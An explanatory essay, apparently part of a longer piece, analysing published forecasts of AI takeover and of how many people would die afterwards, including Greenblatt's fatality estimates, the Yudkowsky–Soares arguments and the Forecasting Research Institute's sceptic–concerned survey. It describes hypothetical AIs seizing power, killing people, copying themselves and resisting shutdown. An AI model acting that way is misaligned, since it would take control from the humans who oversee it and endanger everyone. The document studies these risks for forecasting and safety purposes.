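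No invention has ever driven humanity extinct, so Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that gives a probability above zero even for an event that has never occurred. After seven threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%. With 80 inventions, it gives 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends on how many inventions someone counts as threatening, which is subjective.

Across all the classes, he put the prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% and 4%. For AI control of resources, the range was 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. He gave two means because he averaged in two ways. The 4% and the 16% are arithmetic means, and the other two are geometric means of the odds. A geometric mean multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, so tiny estimates lower it a lot.

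The geometric mean of 26% for fifty years is probably a mistake, because it should fall roughly between the means for ten years (0.8%) and for the whole lifetime of an AI (3.3%). The true value may be 2.6%, with the decimal point misplaced. The averages contain at least one other error, because the 30.5% for AI systems so far is lower than the smallest estimate that went into it, 34.3%.

Freitas-Groff's main finding was that the expected degree of AI control is much larger than the chance of extinction. Correcting the 26% to 2.6% wouldn't overturn this, since 2.6% is still far above 0.03%. A more serious problem is that the gap doesn't appear in the class he gives the most weight, the arrival of a more intelligent species, where the chance of extinction is slightly higher than the share of resources. The gap comes from classes such as governments and automation, which he considers much less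 informative.

The resource figure is an expected share, so it isn't a probability of takeover either. An expected share of 16% could mean a 16% chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that it controls 16% of the economy while humans run the rest. Dividing 4% by 16% therefore would not give the chance of extinction given takeover. Freitas-Groff notes that AI control could even increase human potential, so he expected the true existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between his two sets of figures.

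Critics of reference classes complain that each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replied that people can at least see which comparisons they need to get a high or a low number. Someone who thinks AI will treat humans as humans treated the mammoth should be much more worried than someone who compares AI with earlier inventions. He called the study a "rough, non-academic exercise" and didn't want anyone to treat it as definitive. The study is most useful as evidence that a forecaster can't get either number from history without first choosing a comparison that others can dispute.

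### What splitting gains

Giving separate probabilities for different outcomes shows where people disagree. One commenter under Christiano's post put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80 to 90% and had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing the 46%, the commenter realised that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Much of the apparent disagreement had come from comparing the probability of takeover with the probability of any kind of ruined future.

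News reports still make that comparison. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that influential figures had long echoed Hubinger's position on the chance of AI killing everyone. Its examples include Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of extinction and the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives to things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase doesn't specify whether anyone dies. If he meant mostly survivable disasters, his probability of extinction could be lower than Hinton's.

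A single number can also make a weak argument harder to challenge. *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong essay, argues that P(doom) conflates seven outcomes and so creates an illusion of agreement about what will happen. It adds that when people stop believing in one outcome, they shift their anxiety to another and stay just as worried overall. This is harder for a forecaster who has published separate figures for takeover and for death given takeover. If an argument convinces them that AIs would spare most people, they have to lower the second figure, and their probability of mass death falls too unless they can explain what else has changed.

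How much the split matters for action is less clear. Christiano thought it important whether the chance of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but said the answer made little difference to his own priorities, because a world run by AIs that don't care much about people seems bad for people even if they survive. People who want to prevent takeovers can work on the same problems whatever they expect to happen afterwards. But making AIs obedient wouldn't remove the 9 of the 20 percentage points that Christiano attributes to causes such as war, and might increase them if obedient AIs help people fight.

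Separating takeover from human death still groups very different outcomes together, as Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Humans might receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living and be treated well, or they might live in permanent poverty and oppression. Both count as disempowerment without mass death, so Christiano's 11% for survivable takeovers could include either. Christiano didn't say how he would divide the 11% between them.

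### False precision

Forecasters can sound more certain than they are with each extra number they publish. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of takeover between 12% and 39%, and the probability of mass death given takeover between 25% and 75%. The product is then between 3% and 29%. Publishing only the midpoints, 25.5% and 50%, and their product, 12.75%, would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

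In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Liam Robins, who writes about AI policy, worked through eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason to reject doom. One was that a misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity, so he estimated survival after a loss of control as a separate step. He soon revised the total to 3.38%. During a recorded debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, his estimate rose from 3% to 8%.

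A year later he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026). His beliefs about the eleven claims had barely changed the result, which went from 37.5% to 42.22%. In 2025 he had cut that result to less than a tenth of its size to allow for outside considerations, such as the long history of failed predictions that the world would end. He now thought most of those cuts were wrong. Instead, he gave his own figure a weight of 40% and the superforecasters' figure of 0.88% a weight of 60%:

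0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

Robins says the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 50% would give about 22%, and 70% would give about 13%, so the decimal places in his estimate are meaningless. The two numbers he averaged also describe different events, because the superforecasters' figure is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, not for doom.

Unlike Robins, whose decimals show differences he doesn't believe in, Alexander deliberately rounded his estimates. He thought his P(doom) might be a few points above 20% if nobody pauses AI development and a few points below if a pause remains possible, but he rounded both to 20%, partly because people get annoyed by numbers like 18%. He admitted that he might also be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

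Separate estimates are worth keeping even though they are imprecise. Someone who gives a 20% chance of mass death from AI is assuming something about how often takeovers kill people, even if they have never thought about it. Writing "takeover about one in four, and perhaps half of those kill most people" states that assumption in rough numbers. The commenter who reserved 33% for futures outside every category also put a number on the uncertainty, although nobody can say how many people survive in those futures.

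## How many people would die after an AI takeover

To turn the probability of a takeover into a death toll, a forecaster also has to estimate what share of people a takeover would kill. Christiano's figures were rough guesses, and imply about even odds that most people would die. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 estimate, which Shlegeris mostly agreed with, is more detailed. Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* how he arrived at an expected death toll of 50% of people and a 25% chance of extinction.

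Greenblatt called the notes "pretty low-effort" and doubts that moderate disagreements about the number should change what people do. The notes are still useful because he published most of the steps, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how that affects the estimate.

### What Greenblatt counts

Greenblatt uses "takeover" in the usual sense but excludes cases where a group of humans controls the AIs. He also excludes cases where AIs get their power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deals. Test outcomes A, B and C are therefore takeovers if the AIs seized power, but D may not be. If people gradually sold their influence to AIs that paid as promised, his percentages wouldn't apply.

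He defines death more broadly than usual. If an AI rewired people's brains without their informed consent so that they approved of everything it did, he would count them as dead. He also counts people whom an AI uploads, meaning that it scans their brains and runs them as computer programs, unless they agreed to it or would be fine with it after thinking it over.

Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead, in this sense, within 300 years. It doesn't count as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans.

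The 300 years matter if the danger continues long after the takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models extinction after a takeover as a risk humanity faces at every moment. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would add up to 1% over ten years but 26% over 300. Greenblatt's main causes would probably act much faster.

### The price of sparing people

Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people. AIs might kill them to gain or keep power, or because they want to harm or alter humans. The third way, and the biggest danger by his estimate, is industrial expansion. AIs in full control might build so much, so quickly, that Earth became uninhabitable. He thinks this would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason at all to keep people alive.

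The main argument for survival is the one Nesov relied on, that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. It could move everyone into shelters before conditions became deadly, which Greenblatt thinks would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact would cause a longer delay, which he estimates at under three years.

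A delay is costly mainly because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, but at the rate Ord gives, the losses are tiny.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion |
| Three years | 1 in 1.7 billion |

Even the longest delay reduces what the AI could eventually have by less than a billionth, so an AI that cared only very slightly about human survival might accept the delay.

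Greenblatt sees two reasons why an AI might care enough to keep humans alive. It might have picked up some concern for people in training, or someone else might reward it for sparing them. The reward might come from aliens it expects to meet one day. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. A kind civilisation might also simulate AIs that believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that show mercy. A real AI would then have a reason to show mercy in case it was in such a simulation.

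In a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his case for human survival comes from trade and 40% from the AI's own concern for humans. The trade part depends on bargains with aliens or other distant civilisations, which nobody can test.

A slight concern might also fail to save people:

- **Impatience.** An AI that badly wants results now might lose far more from a month's delay, by its own standards, than a billionth of what it values. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, because they care less about distant gains and are more open to deals with humans.
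- **Competition.** If several AIs were racing to expand, one that stopped to build shelters could lose a large share of the resources to the others.
- **Error.** An AI might be slightly in favour of keeping people alive but never get around to it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny, cheap goals unrelated to their main work.

He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68% chance that the motivation exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Because some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, he ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity,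 including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The survivors in Greenblatt's calculation may not have good lives. An AI that cared only slightly about humans could wreck the planet's environment and keep humanity in shelters, and Greenblatt would still count them as survivors.

### From three causes to one half

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share die | Chance of extinction | Expected share killed |
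|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself | not given | 5%* | about 25%* |
| A wish to harm or alter humans | 8% | 4% | not given |

*If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

Greenblatt is very unsure how many people the takeover itself would kill, and says it could be most of humanity or almost nobody. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill many people, because it would be less confident of winning while billions of potential opponents were alive. Failed attempts by other AIs could add to the toll. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and mass killing could provoke a stronger response.

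Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the fact that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Several commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI wouldn't need one. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, yet avoiding bloodshed is often still their best strategy. Another commenter answered that such rulers avoid massacres because they fear sanctions. An AI that no longer needed to trade with anyone would have no reason to fear sanctions, so the comparison with coups is only weak evidence that a takeover would spare people.

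Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely but possible that an AI would want to harm humans. Humans feature heavily in the data AIs learn from, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. But he expects that most AIs would, on reflection, want something less specific than a particular fate for the people alive at the time.

The extinction figures combine as follows:

15% + (85% × 5%) + 4% ≈ 23%.

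He rounds this up to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of takeovers, he estimates that 35% of people die on average. He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but his other numbers roughly reproduce it. Leaving out the extinctions, expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover itself about 21%. If a wish to harm humans kills another 3%, and the three causes act independently, then 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64%, survive and 36% die. The last step is

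0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

With today's population, that is an expected toll of about 4.2 billion deaths. Nearly half of them come from the cases where everyone dies, and the rest from takeovers that leave survivors.

Greenblatt has changed his estimates several times. In 2023 he put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and thought two-thirds of those cases would be complete extinction, which implies a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25%. If this new 25% covers only extinction caused by expansion, it replaces the 15% above and raises the total to about 33%. If it covers every cause, the total hasn't changed.

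### Caring a little and paying a little

One commenter thought Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about humans with giving them a small share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might mildly prefer a universe with humans in it but always find a better use for the resources needed to keep them.

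With four billion galaxies in reach, an AI that delays a month to keep humans alive would lose about seven billion stars. That is a small share of the total, but an AI that weighs human survival directly against everything else it could do with those stars may well decide not to spare humans.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a fixed share of its wealth however rich it turns out to be. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter agreed that many humans care this way but didn't expect it of a typical AI trained by trial and error to earn rewards. Both are guessing about the psychology of AIs that nobody has built, and the death toll depends heavily on who is right.

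A commenter on Redwood Research's blog accepted the structure of the argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would care even a little. This is how the calculation changes with that one input, before Greenblatt's later adjustments:

| Chance of a small motivation | Chance that it exists and is enough | Chance that expansion kills a large share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 68% | 32% |
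| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 12.5% (the commenter) | 10% | 90% |

An AI could also spare people because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, even if it were far stronger than humans. It considers a world in which humans can still punish a superintelligence, then AIs that compete with one another for what humans produce, and then a single AI without rivals. The bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

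This protection would last only as long as human work was worth more to the AI than the resources people use. Yudkowsky points out that the theory of trade didn't save horses when cars arrived. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, argues more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly everyone to die

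In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI that was truly indifferent to humans would destroy them. It could use the energy in living things, and it could also take the Sun's energy, which would leave the Earth to freeze. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thought killing them would be easier than guarding against that. A commenter replied that an AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human. Soares also wrote that making an AI care about humans at least a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

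Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argued that a superintelligence would not spare us just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, which is about the same share as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

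Greenblatt also expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone. He disagrees about how likely AIs are to be completely indifferent.

Christiano, replying to Soares, thought there was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. In his view, killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano observed that people would happily spend more than that on things like the feelings of fictional characters and respect for gods they don't believe in.

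His 50% is still very high because he saw other ways for people to die. He thought the most likely was a conflict between AIs, where moving a few days faster could decide who wins, even though it barely changes the total resources available. Weak AIs might also kill people to prevail, and some AIs might kill them out of impatience or dislike of humans. He thought people could also die because AIs were purely indifferent to them, but he considered this less likely than any of the other causes.

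Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He conceded that an AI could plausibly store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he wouldn't call that survival. Greenblatt might call it survival if the people concerned turned out to be happy with it, so a small part of their disagreement is about what counts as death.

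In a later exchange, Christiano argued that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures, so it was odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. He added that AIs learn from human writing and that being kind to humans helps them during training. Soares objected that there are many ways to "care" about weaker creatures, and most would leave us dead. He hadn't tried to calculate his confidence in this and wasn't sure he would put it above 90%. By the end, he had moved slightly towards thinking that an AI would keep people alive and distort them.

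Yudkowsky and Soares developed the objection in 2025 in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book. They imagine an AI that grants every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. Another AI counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. A third keeps humans but edits them to suit its taste, much as we might edit parasites out of nature.

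These examples are better evidence that life under such an AI would be bad than that everyone would die. People are still alive in some of them, though Greenblatt's definition would count anyone the AI had changed beyond recognition as dead. Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat the examples as predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

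### Levin's forecast of few deaths or nearly total ones

In 2026, John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued that the optimists and the pessimists were both partly right. He expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, and considers anything in between very unlikely.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight desperately if they saw the environment becoming deadly. Either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI would need an oddly balanced set of goals to take power gently and then let billions die as a side effect. Levin also thinks defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are full, and an army can protect civilians until it loses.

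He compares a takeover to an aeroplane accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by letting humans live, because today's AIs often seem confused or malicious when they defy people.

These are good reasons to expect more extreme outcomes than an average suggests, but they don't rule out an outcome in which many people die and many survive. In some disasters, such as air crashes, usually almost everyone dies or almost everyone survives. But wars and plagues have usually killed a fraction of a population, even where its defences failed. An AI could also kill a great many people while it was still weak, then stop once the survivors no longer posed a threat.

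Levin gives probabilities for every possible future with superintelligence, including those without a takeover.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction of people live on in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

He writes that this comes to around 89% expected fatalities if there is a takeover. He doesn't state a probability of takeover, but the arithmetic works if the first two rows are takeovers, the third isn't, and the disasters in the second row kill half of humanity on average:

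(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%.

This excludes outcome C, since a bloodless takeover would belong in the third row. If 10 of that row's 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the expected share of deaths would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. If 29 were, it would fall to 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. The second row could also include disasters like E, in which humans stay in control, and removing those would raise the 89%. Levin's figure therefore depends as much on which futures count as takeovers as on how deadly he thinks AIs would be.

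Levin describes his estimate as arithmetically closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. About 11% of people survive a takeover in his forecast, compared with 50% in Greenblatt's. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect 1% to survive, Levin's figure is eleven times theirs, while Greenblatt's is less than five times Levin's.

### The same takeover probability, a different headline

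Suppose Greenblatt and Levin both put the probability of a takeover at 37%, the figure that Levin's arithmetic implies.

| | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of takeover | 37% | 37% |
| Extinction, given takeover | 25% | 78% |
| Overall probability of extinction | 9% | 29% |
| Expected share killed, given takeover | 50% | 89% |
| Overall expected share killed | about 19% | 33% |

Levin's extinction figures are slightly too high for a strict comparison, because they include futures in which a tiny fraction of people survive. In this example, the two men agree completely about how likely AIs are to take over. But a newspaper could report that Levin gives human extinction a 29% chance and the other man gives it 9%, and most readers would conclude that Levin thinks a takeover is three times as likely.

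Greenblatt's expected death toll is more than half of Levin's, although his probability of extinction is less than a third of Levin's. The death tolls are closer because they include deaths in takeovers that leave survivors, which a forecast of extinction omits.

An average can also mislead because very different forecasts can produce the same one. Two forecasters could both say that a takeover would kill 50% of people in expectation, even if one is certain that every takeover would kill exactly half of humanity and the other sees a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does.

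| If AIs take over | Exactly half die | Everyone or no one dies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share killed | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that more than 10% die | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of extinction | 0% | 50% |
| Survivors | 4.15 billion for certain | 8.3 billion or none |

A randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of dying in both columns, but the forecaster on the left would give a higher probability of global catastrophe, and the forecaster on the right would give a higher probability of extinction.

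In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll that closed around the start of 2026, the median respondent gave a 15% chance that AI as capable as humans would cause mass loss of life, and a 15% chance that it would disempower humanity without doing so. These figures suggest that about half of the bad outcomes would be deadly, much as Christiano thought, though only a dozen people or fewer answered each question. They don't show whether "mass loss of life" meant a tenth of humanity or all of it. Greenblatt's two numbers are more informative together than alone, because a 25% chance of extinction with an average of 50% fits neither of the imaginary forecasts.

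## How time horizon and assumptions change what is counted

Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years. Many published questions stop at 2100, so they would exclude an extinction he would count, such as one where a takeover in 2090 killed the last human in 2150. Forecasts can leave out slow and non-lethal outcomes in particular, even if the forecaster thinks they are likely, because the deadline comes too soon, an assumption excludes them, or the question requires a cause that nobody could identify.

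### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament left experts and superforecasters far apart on AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. The disagreement led the institute to run an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

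*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, described the follow-up project and its 22 participants in March 2024. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

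The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, but three of them credited the political and public reaction to AI risk that spring, not anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

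Participants also looked for questions whose answers in 2030 would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. Much of the rest arose because the sceptics thought humanity would die out by 2100 only if many things went wrong, while the concerned group thought its survival depended on many things going right.

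A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to. Another replied that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions probably isn't good enough. Both points are reasonable, and a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't settle which is right.

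### An "existential catastrophe" that excludes dystopia

The project defines existential catastrophe much more narrowly than Bostrom or Ord does. Its definition covers human extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. A collapse is unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (it was about $100 trillion in 2022) or the population stays below one million.

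Of the six test outcomes, only A clearly counts. B counts only if the survivors' economy shrinks by about 99%. C and D don't count, even if the loss of control is permanent. E and F don't count either, because humanity survives both without a permanent collapse. Despite the name, the 0.12% and 20% are therefore close to probabilities of extinction and aren't directly comparable with Ord's one in ten.

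Two participants changed their forecasts partly because of what the definition covered. One sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if it led to extinction only in 2120 or 2220. The same person later went down to 0.2%, partly after working out that the economic collapse in the definition implied the death of at least 85% of humanity.

One concerned participant lowered their headline figure from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, at least at first. For example, an AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep humans alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant put the chance of a takeover without extinction at 10%, which matches the fall in the headline figure. Anyone who saw only the headline figure would think the participant had become less worried about AI taking over.

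### Widening the definition and moving the deadline

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of outcomes. Six counted as severe:

- extinction because humans misuse AI
- extinction because AI intends it
- extinction by accident or as a side effect
- a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, without extinction
- very low well-being because humans deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example to build a surveillance state
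- very low well-being because of AI, without any human intending it.

The researchers measured well-being by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. They defined "very low" as a score below 4 in the median country. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, with a score of 5.7.

Participants gave separate probabilities that at least one of the six outcomes would happen before 2100, between 2100 and 2200, and between 2200 and 3023. With these answers, a reader can change the definition first and then the deadline.

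| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the six severe outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the six in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Widening the definition raises the higher estimate from 20% to 35% and the lower one from 0.12% to 7.6%. This reduces the ratio between them from 167 to 4.6, which removes most of the disagreement by that measure, and the extra nine centuries reduce the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and only the longer deadline narrows it, to 10. Both measures are valid, but percentage points matter more for comparing expected losses, because a rise of 15 points adds more expected harm than a rise of about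 7.5 points if the harm is the same.

The sceptics' figure rises by about 7.5 points with the wider definition and by about 22 points with the longer deadline. The concerned group's figure rises by 15 and 5 points respectively. A full breakdown would need a fourth number, the probability of extinction or collapse alone over a thousand years. Some of the sceptics' 22-point increase comes from extinction if they think extinction will become much more likely after 2100; otherwise, nearly all of it comes from outcomes that many people survive.

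The 30% and 40% are also less exact than they look. Rosenberg and colleagues got them by subtracting from 100% the median probability that none of the six outcomes would happen. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and adding those for the three periods gives 39.6% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group, which reverses the order of the two groups.

The two groups also had different disasters in mind. These are the median probabilities participants gave for each outcome by 2100, with the three kinds of extinction added together.

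| By 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | under 0.1% | 15.5% |
| Population below half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being through deliberate human misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |

Almost all of the sceptics' risk by 2100 comes from survivable outcomes, mostly misery without mass death, while about two-thirds of the concerned group's risk is extinction. The sceptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group to both kinds of very low well-being. The survey didn't divide the later periods by outcome, so it is unknown which disasters make up most of the sceptics' 30%. The similar totals of 30% and 40% are therefore weak evidence that the groups had come to expect the same future.

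The two groups also differ on when the risk falls. The concerned group assigned 35 of its 40 percentage points to the years before 2100. The sceptics thought the next century slightly more dangerous than the rest of this one, at about 0.12 percentage points a year compared with 0.10. One sceptic said his view of AI risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build a superintelligence, for it to go wrong and for it to kill everyone.

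Such answers may be unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. In one large forecasting project that tested superforecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The participants in the Rosenberg study also answered in spring 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, and may think differently now.

Even the widest definition of doom leaves out an AI takeover if people are content afterwards. If AIs took over without bloodshed and humans grew richer, people might rate their lives above 8 out of 10. That outcome would fall in the survey's best category, to which the concerned group gave a 38% probability. Some of that 38% may come from futures in which humans no longer decide anything important.

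### When AI becomes the main force in the world

One survey question was about power instead of harm. Participants gave the year, if any, when they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI would also have to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

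This 405-year gap is surprising because both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would think better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need humans and that machines would be slower to master physical work. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", and Rosenberg and colleagues take this to mean that those three gave displacement less than a 50% chance.

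A date implies a lower limit on a probability. A person who answers 2045 presumably thinks displacement by then is at least 50% likely. If the same person gives extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 a 20% chance, at least 30 points must be for futures in which AI becomes the main force without either disaster by 2100. Even if all of that person's 35% for the six severe outcomes involved displacement, at least 15 points would remain for futures in which displacement occurs and none of the six happens this century.

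Those 15 points could include C, D, or a future in which AI runs the world as people want it to. The displacement question covers all of them because it doesn't specify how AI got its power or whether people object. Some participants said they didn't necessarily see displacement as bad. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that their definition of "AI takeover", which is presumably this one, may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good. The question therefore captures quiet losses of control much better than a death toll does, but it can't separate them from successes.

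### What happens when forecasters assume powerful AI

Assumptions can change a forecast as much as a deadline can. In the institute's 2026 panel, assuming rapid instead of slow AI progress raised the median expert's probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%.

After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar gives the medians for the 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts who answered.

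| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row is lower than the tournament's main results because it includes only people who answered the later survey.

Superforecasters' estimates appear to more than quadruple when they assume AGI, but the question also changed. The original question was whether AI would cause extinction or cut the population below 5,000. The follow-up was only about the probability of human extinction and did not specify a cause, so a literal reader would have included nuclear war and asteroids. In the tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, without assuming AGI. If they read the follow-up literally, the assumption may have made almost no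 difference.

More probably, most of them took the question to be about AI. In that case, someone who held both median views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because

P(AI extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(AI extinction given AGI by 2070),

and 0.225% ÷ 1% is 22.5%.

Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 is a fairer test of the time horizon's effect, since the event and the assumption stay the same. The superforecasters' figure triples, while the experts' rises by a sixth. As in the 2023 collaboration, a later deadline makes the most difference to the forecasts of people who expect slow change. Both rows count only extinction, so a later deadline doesn't add any outcomes that humans survive.

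The same assumption can raise one person's estimate and lower another's. The 2023 participants considered how the risk by 2100 would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference.

A concerned participant with the alias Vincent gave existential catastrophe a 60% chance with such fast growth and about 14% without it, because he saw the growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to do great harm. Another, Stella, gave 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. She had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took the growth to mean that people had already learned to control very powerful AI, which removed most of the danger.

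### Gradual disempowerment and outcome D

Outcome D, in which humans gradually lose influence without an attack or mass death, is missing from most of these forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental AI progress could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that society depends on. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, even without a hostile AI.

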